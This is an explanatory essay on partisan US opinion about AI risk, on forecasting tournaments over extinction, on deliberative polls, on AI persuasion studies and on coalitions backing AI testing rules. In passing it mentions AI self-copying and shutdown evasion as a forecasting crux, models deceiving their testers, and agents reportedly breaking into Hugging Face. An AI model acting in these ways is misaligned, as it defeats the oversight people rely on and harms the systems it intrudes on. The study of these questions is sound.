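| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 73% | 80% | *Trump and AI* |
| Late September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about half | about three-quarters | Los Angeles Times |
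| 9–13 October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% | The Pulse of NH |
| After the November 2026 midterms | Concerned about misleading AI political content | over 75% | 69% | WSHU |

Each row of the table is based on a different question, so the table doesn't show a trend. The July and October results could both be true even if nobody changed their mind in between. Suppose that 85% of each party think AI is risky, but 50% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans think the risk is high. There would be no gap between the parties in the share who see some risk, but a 20-point gap in the share who see a high risk.

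Some of the partisan gap existed before the posts. By May, a Fox News poll had found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI use was moving too fast, a question close to the one AP-NORC asked in September. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported another Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI, and Democrats were again more cautious. The national share who thought AI was moving too fast did not jump after the summer incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in September, though Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer.

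Polls taken just after the posts found little sign of a sudden split. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, found that views of AI did not closely follow party lines. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. A few days may be too short for a cue to reach people who pay little attention to politics, so these polls are more useful as a baseline for later ones than as evidence that the posts had no effect.

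The October poll offers another test, because it asked about several harms.

| High risk that AI will... | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| increase economic inequality | 36% | 66% | 30 points |
| lead to human extinction | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| leave people unable to make their own decisions | 55% | 68% | 13 points |

The partisan gap is almost twice as wide on inequality as on extinction. If Trump's posts about AI taking over and destroying humanity were the main cause of the division, the gap should be widest on extinction. The pattern fits Jacobson and colleagues' account better, because inequality was a Democratic issue long before AI. Borwein and colleagues, who surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, likewise found that beliefs about who will win and lose from AI already follow party lines. Trump's posts may still have widened the gap on extinction, but a single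 poll can't show whether they did.

A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether individual Republicans became less worried after 14 September. It would also identify people who changed party but not their view of AI. If Republicans who fear AI start calling themselves independents, average worry among the remaining Republicans will fall even if nobody has become less worried.

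To measure the effect of a party leader's name, researchers could describe the same testing plan to three random groups of voters, telling one group that Trump proposed it, another that a leading Democrat did, and the third nothing about its source. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show how much Trump's name changes support and whether Republicans turn against a plan because a Democrat proposed it. The Americans for Responsible Innovation poll used only the version with Trump's name, so we can't tell how much of its 77% support was for the plan and how much was for him.

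### Disagreement about the danger and about the regulator

The clearest partisan reversal on AI is in confidence in the government to regulate it, and has little to do with how dangerous people think the technology is. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Respondents were judging Biden's administration in the first survey and Trump's in the second.

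Anderson and Bishop found the same thing in March 2025 when Pew asked about other regulators. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the European Union.

Officials show a similar pattern. Hatz and her colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in each of 2022 and 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most of AI's effects, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. That gap narrowed from 32 points to 16 in the year when ChatGPT made AI familiar, as support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

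Democrats and Republicans also agree more about what the government should do than the quarrel over Trump suggests. In the October poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. AP-NORC found that most people in both parties think it is important for the government to keep AI under human control. They differ more on other priorities. Republicans give more weight to growth and competition with China, and Democrats give more to the environment.

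Voters don't consistently trust either party more on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the October poll, 26% trusted Democrats more, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. Candidates have a reason to compete for those who trust neither, since 71% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. If Democrats win those voters decisively, the climate precedent suggests that some Republicans will start to doubt the danger.

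A Democrat who is terrified of AI might oppose a federal licensing office while Trump's appointees run it, and support the same office if a Democrat becomes president in 2029. A Republican who is just as frightened might do the reverse. Pollsters who ask only about "government regulation" could easily conclude that both had changed their minds about AI, even though neither had changed their estimate of the danger.

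## What long argument and public deliberation change

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent four months arguing about AI and other threats to humanity, while most voters never spend even an afternoon on the arguments about AI. Participants could also win money for arguing well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part. About half were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly about events less than two years away.

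Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would soon have answers, but not on questions such as extinction in 2100, so it also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views on AI risk. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

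Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had hoped for more. Its author, Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and could not absorb them while answering dozens of other questions. Some participants complained that discussion tailed off and that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

### Two months of argument between 22 people

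The institute tried to meet these objections in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Risk Analysis, 2025) is a shorter account of the project.

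The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

The sceptics and the worried group estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

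Little of even this small convergence came from the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a fact about the past, the rate at which other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

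Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each camp listed most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics knew that the worried group thought alignment was hard and progress fast, and the worried group knew that the sceptics thought it very difficult to kill everyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary found one gap. The worried group had argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when they described that group's case. The omission matters because this argument reverses the sceptics' own argument that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out.

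Another reader argued that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This is a reasonable point, but those records come from short-term questions, and the sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the other side. A third reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain more steps than someone who expects things to go on as before.

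### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind on the larger dispute. The 22 participants and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues first scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change her estimate. Take a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI gains these abilities, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. Writing C for the crux and U for the catastrophe, her score is

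P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the size of a move from p to q. The logarithms give small probabilities more weight than a count of percentage points would. With logarithms to base 10, her score is 0.0045. An infallible oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so this question is worth about 2% of perfect knowledge.

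The other score, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. The report works through an example with two participants it calls Blake and Yael. It uses the crux that came out best overall, which is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

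| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the discovery is, so the researchers combine their probabilities by multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives a probability of 22%. With that probability, the average gap between Blake and Yael after they learn the answer is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

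The reduction depends on whose probabilities we use. The expected gap after 2030 is still 22.7 points by Yael's figures, since she can't expect her own estimate to fall. It is 20.9 points by Blake's, because he expects the tests to find nothing and Yael to be reassured. Most of the predicted agreement in this case therefore comes from Blake expecting Yael to move toward his view.

### Which questions would narrow the gap

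The next table covers some of the questions and shows how much of their disagreement the median pair of opponents should expect each answer to remove. A minus sign means the pair should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

| Question | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 5.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.1% |
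| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 1.6% |
| The computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold within a month | 1.4% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | −1.5% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | −2.0% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year by 2070 | −5.3% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | −10.3% |

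These percentages can't be added up because the events are connected. With 11 people in each camp, the exact ranking of most questions could be due to chance. No single question in the set comes close to settling the dispute.

The question about alignment researchers divides people because only one camp trusts those researchers. If the researchers became much less worried, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Among the questions that will be answered by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, though loyalty to a group could produce the same answers.

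Participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for AI risk. Ten thought that growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. People who disagree about AI risk may therefore still disagree after seeing the growth figures.

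The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much the answer to any question can be expected to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe that she has more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1% later, because her expected future estimate would then be higher than her present one. She could still change her mind a great deal if something she thought very unlikely happened. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, but would raise her estimate of catastrophe tenfold if it occurred.

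### Agreement over a thousand years

The two camps were much closer on some other questions. "Severe harm" in the table means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or reduces average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
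| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm at some time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

(The medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole, because different people can be in the middle each time.)

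The sceptics also thought AI could cause harm. Many called their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that he considered a 1% risk high. But they expected AI to lack important abilities, especially physical ones, for a long time, and thought that society might choose not to deploy a dangerous system or might find it too expensive.

Views about the next thousand years are close partly because "severe harm" includes outcomes that humanity would survive. This closeness may not help much with policy, because someone who expects the danger after 2200 has little reason to support a moratorium now, even if someone who expects it before 2050 may think nothing is more urgent.

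### What the missed forecasts show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had improved faster than both the superforecasters and the experts expected, and the superforecasters had been further off. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

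The experts' better forecasts don't show that they are also right about extinction. Suppose someone trusted the experts and superforecasters equally and averaged their extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38% to get 1.7%. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters', so by Bayes' rule her trust in the experts should rise from 50% to 79%. Even if she applied all of this trust to their extinction estimate, her own would rise only to about 2.4%. The other three results would raise it further, but all four measure much the same trend and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

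Her trust may not carry over at all. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, and they were less accurate on both. Their better results on AI could come partly from a general tendency to expect rapid change. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate. Extending existing trends was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

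The missed forecasts weaken one reason for doubt, that progress would be too slow to produce dangerous AI by 2100. Results from a mathematics contest give no evidence about another reason, that even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone. The median sceptic in the 2023 project had already said that AI solving novel mathematical problems would hardly affect her estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

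### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Forecasters are an unusual group, and many of them had thought about AI risk for years. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what ordinary people would think after studying an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to meet, usually for a weekend. They send participants briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator and agree on questions to ask experts who disagree with each other. At the end, they answer the original questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a common position. Organisers also survey a control group that doesn't take part in the meeting, to estimate how much opinion would have changed without it.

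Views can change a lot in such a weekend. When Fishkin and his colleagues brought together about 500 American voters in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. About a year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group.

In October 2023 Meta, which builds AI models, and Stanford University held a similar online forum about chatbots with roughly 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, most were willing to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations and behave in humanlike ways, provided that users knew. Meta chose the subject, how a chatbot should treat its users, so the results are weak evidence about whether people would come to fear or dismiss loss of control.

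A citizens' assembly takes longer and ends in recommendations. Organisers send invitations to randomly chosen households and draw lots among the people who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Over several weekends, members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence at tables with trained facilitators, and draft and vote on proposals. The authority that called the assembly then replies. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium gathered 60 residents for three weekends to write messages to European leaders about AI.

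An assembly's recommendations show what its members could agree on, but not how much their views changed. Measuring that would require a control group and questionnaires before and after the assembly, as in a deliberative poll. An assembly on AI risk could also ask members how likely they think specific harms are, which would show whether those who voted for the same rule had also come to agree on the risks.

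### An evening at Harvard

The clearest before-and-after figures on extinction come from a much less balanced event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's questions and objections for 35 minutes and the audience's for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event.

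Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
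| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's familiarity was not significantly related to their estimates. Afterwards, those who knew least were the most worried. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it could easily be due to chance.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the comparison. There was no control group or later survey. Although the poll was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Confidence rose most among people who knew little. Kestin and Soares treat the rise as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but it could equally mean that an hour with a fluent speaker makes newcomers feel surer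 than they should. A similar evening with Narayanan or LeCun as the speaker would help to test this. If newcomers become confident in whatever they hear first, their estimates of the risk should fall by a similar amount.

### Arguing from the other side's values

Soares made much the same case to everyone in the room, whereas moral reframing fits the argument to the listener's values. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer tested it in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). Conservatives who read an article describing pollution as contamination of pure places and bodies came to support environmental protection about as much as liberals did. An article about the harm people do to nature didn't have this effect.

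In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found that conservatives were more open to same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals were more open to military spending when the argument was that the armed forces help poor people and minorities to get ahead. Yet when the researchers asked participants to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to that side's values.

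A campaigner on AI could appeal to a traditionalist's concern for the family and to an egalitarian's distrust of corporate power. Researchers could test such messages by randomly giving Republicans and Democrats a fairness message, a tradition message or an unrelated text, and surveying them again a month later. They should ask about support for a law separately from the probability of each harm. A traditionalist who backs an audit law to protect the family agrees with Ruth and Omar on the policy, but he may still think loss of control is a fantasy.

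### Machines that mediate and machines that persuade

An AI system can prepare a different argument for every voter, which a human campaigner can't do. It can also look for wording that a whole group will accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that does this, the Habermas Machine, and described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one with the best predicted support. Members criticise the statement and the system revises it. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

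Also in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. About 2,200 Americans explained to GPT-4 why they believed one, and it answered with evidence against their particular reasons. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Part of the explanation could have been that people listen to a machine with less suspicion because they don't see it as belonging to a party. A 2025 follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this and found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. The speaker's identity may still matter a little. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their debate opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But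 that result is only a correlation, and some may have decided their opponent was an AI because they had come to agree with it.

In the newest research, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with the best human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts included world championship debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when these experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

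The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length. This fits Costello's finding that specific facts changed minds that many psychologists had thought closed. But in a 2025 study of almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

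### Whether persuasion by a machine is understanding

Suppose a chatbot talks to every voter in a country, and they all come to put the risk of losing control of AI at 10%. They would agree on a probability, but they might not have a shared understanding of the danger. The chatbot may have told Ruth about models that deceive their testers and Omar about reckless companies, since those arguments persuaded them. Because the conversations were private, neither would know that the other had changed their mind. Publishing the results would let them know that, but it wouldn't give them a shared understanding of the danger.

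A voter who has understood an argument should be able to explain it without the chatbot, state the best objection to it, and say what evidence would change her mind. The forecasters of 2023 could do much of this and still disagreed. A voter could also be persuaded without being able to do all of it. Researchers could easily add questions that test these abilities to a persuasion experiment.

They could also have the same system argue for the opposite conclusion to a second group. If it moved both groups equally far, its success in convincing people would not be evidence about the danger, though some of the facts it supplied might be. This is especially concerning for AI risk because the companies that build these systems profit from what the public believes about them.

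Having two AI systems argue while a person judges may be safer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who already held strong beliefs. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single system. Researchers could mark those answers right or wrong, but for a claim about extinction by 2100, they could only check whether the judges had understood both sides.

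### Why experts barely moved and newcomers did

The forecasters argued for months and hardly changed their views, while newcomers at Harvard moved 12 points in an hour. One reason is that the researchers chose the 22 forecasters of 2023 because they disagreed strongly, so the group was unlikely to include anyone whom the usual arguments could easily persuade. Academics who enter adversarial collaborations are also committed to a position, yet *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% called it complicated. Those academics could usually test the disputed point with an experiment, which nobody can do for extinction.

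Weak prior views probably matter as well. Someone who has never thought about whether an AI would resist being switched off learns something from the first good argument she hears, while someone who has heard it twenty times has already taken it into account. The Harvard figures are consistent with this, since people who already knew more changed their views less after the same talk. But newcomers may also have changed their views more because they had not yet heard the best replies.

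The forecasters heard both sides at length, so some arguments should have cancelled out, while the Harvard audience mostly heard one side. The two kinds of event also measured different things. A sceptic who doubles her estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% barely changes the average in percentage points, although proportionally she has changed her mind as much as someone who goes from 10% to 20%.

Timing may exaggerate the difference further. The forecasters had weeks to reconsider an argument that had impressed them on a call, and to hear the reply. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience as the event ended, before anyone had time to reconsider or to discuss it with a sceptic.

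## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Ruth and Omar can pass their audit law before forecasters agree about extinction, even though she worries about loss of control and he worries about biased hiring. Difficulties arise when circumstances later change and the people who passed the law find they want different things from it.

### A consensus, a truce and a shortcut

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with irreconcilable religious and moral beliefs could live together under just laws. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. For example, a Christian and an atheist may both think religious freedom is right without accepting each other's reasons. The Christian may defend it because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and the atheist because he thinks adults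 should run their own lives.

Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power. His example was sixteenth-century toleration between Catholics and Protestants. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither could win. To tell the two kinds of agreement apart, we have to ask what each side would do if it became much stronger.

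In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a particular rule or decision without agreeing on the general theory behind it. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they fear for the ecosystem, or because an obscure animal might yield a medicine. Rawls wanted people to agree on the basic principles of a society, but Sunstein noticed that they often find it easier to agree on a specific decision and leave the principles unspoken. He also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract idea such as equality but disagree about what it requires.

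### One rule, four reasons

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that no company may release a leading AI model until independent testers have examined it. Each supporter favors the rule because of something she values combined with something she believes about AI.

- A bishop believes that God gave every person a dignity no machine has. She thinks chatbots can lead lonely people, especially children, to treat a product as a person, so she wants someone outside the company to check for this first.
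- A union organiser wants workers to have a say in how their jobs change. He has read *We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 200 economists, executives and others warned that AI could change work faster than the Industrial Revolution did, as described in CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). He wants workers to know what a model can do before their employer buys it.
- A general has a duty to defend her country. She believes a model could help an enemy write malware or make a pathogen, so she wants testers to try those tasks before the enemy can.
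- Ruth wants humanity to survive. She believes a model could escape human control, and that nobody could recall it afterwards.

People can agree on a rule without accepting each other's premises. Their agreement becomes harder to maintain when they have to write the tests and decide what should happen after a bad result.

| Supporter | What testers should look for | What should follow if they find it |
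|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Emotional manipulation of vulnerable users | Keep the model away from children |
| Union organiser | Ability to replace or rank workers | Publish the result and let workers bargain |
| General | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Restrict the model to approved users |
| Ruth | Deception and attempts to avoid shutdown | Stop developing the model |

The general and Ruth may be less natural allies than they seem, because a model that fails the general's test may be one the general wants for her own army. A law could include all four tests, though each would add cost and delay. All four people have moral reasons, but Sunstein's term fits their agreement better than Rawls's because a testing rule is much narrower than a principle of justice.

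### Agreeing on what to stop

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from President Trump's budget bill that would have penalised states for regulating AI over the next ten years. The provision, which newspapers called a moratorium, would have halted state lawmaking on AI but not AI development.

Opponents of the moratorium had very different reasons. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted states to go on protecting children and musicians, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Senator Blackburn's office, added conservatives to the list of people it said technology companies exploit. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, spoke of consumer protection. Some Republicans objected that the provision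 put popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, wrote afterwards that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now", as quoted by The Markup (2025). The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

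They agreed that states could keep making AI laws. They left open what those laws should contain, whether Congress should ever override them, and how dangerous AI is.

The 99 votes also make the agreement look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after his compromise with Blackburn collapsed. That compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. If he was right, those concessions could have split the coalition.

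The dispute continued after the vote. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). About two weeks after the election, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive.

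The timing suggests that the terms of the truce changed with the balance of power. But party advantage doesn't explain why 17 Republican governors opposed their own party's provision in 2025. Governors of both parties were still defending state authority in late November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They wanted the federal government to handle national and international risks and states to govern how people use AI. They may sincerely believe in states' rights, but this position also preserves their own power.

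The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, aimed to stop AI companies rather than lawmakers. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until both scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. They included Hinton and Bengio; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

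According to CyberScoop, the fears listed with the statement included unemployment, loss of human control and dignity, threats to national security, and harm to humanity's existence. Someone could sign because of any one of these. The prohibition doesn't specify who would enforce it, what would count as superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

The conditions for lifting the ban also suit some signatories better than others. If researchers learned to control superintelligence, signatories who had feared extinction would have much less reason to keep the ban, but those who had signed to protect jobs or human dignity would still object, and would have to hope that the public still opposed building it.

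### Agreeing on what to prepare

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down AI that builds better AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies.

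On the first day, 70 of the letter's 1,134 signatories so far had left public comments on its website. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces these comments, which differ a great deal.

| Signatory | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The pace isn't dangerous yet, but it could become so. |
| David Clyde | OpenAI | He is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon. |
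| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a plan is better than a panic. |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The United States should keep its lead while competitors advance. |
| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments need binding rules now, for jobs, democracy and the environment as well as safety. |

Dean Ball, who doubts that anyone can predict AI's risks, signed as an employee of OpenAI. He wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent.

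The signatories did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how long it would last. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi defends this vagueness as a deliberate choice that let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Soares objects to it because he thinks the phrase "address emerging risks" lets the public imagine today's security failures while many signatories have the end of humanity in mind.

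The comments partly address Soares's point, since anyone can read them and see how much the signatories differ. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. But only 6% of the first day's signatories explained why they signed, and most employees did not sign. thezvi quoted a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's had signed, based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each company.

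*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* came from a more thorough attempt to find disagreements. Some of its authors had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, as they explained in Asterisk, were surprised to find none. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that auditors should examine models during training as well as at the end, and that it was generally good for AI to spread through the economy. The paper is the only one of these four agreements that includes detailed forecasts.

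They did not settle what should happen when a model fails an audit. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that controls are enough to manage the risk if alignment remains unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor might therefore accept a failed model with strict limits on what it could do, while Kokotajlo's team might want the company to stop and fix it.

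### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

People who work on bias or fraud have little reason to join a coalition if they think their allies' cause takes attention from theirs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

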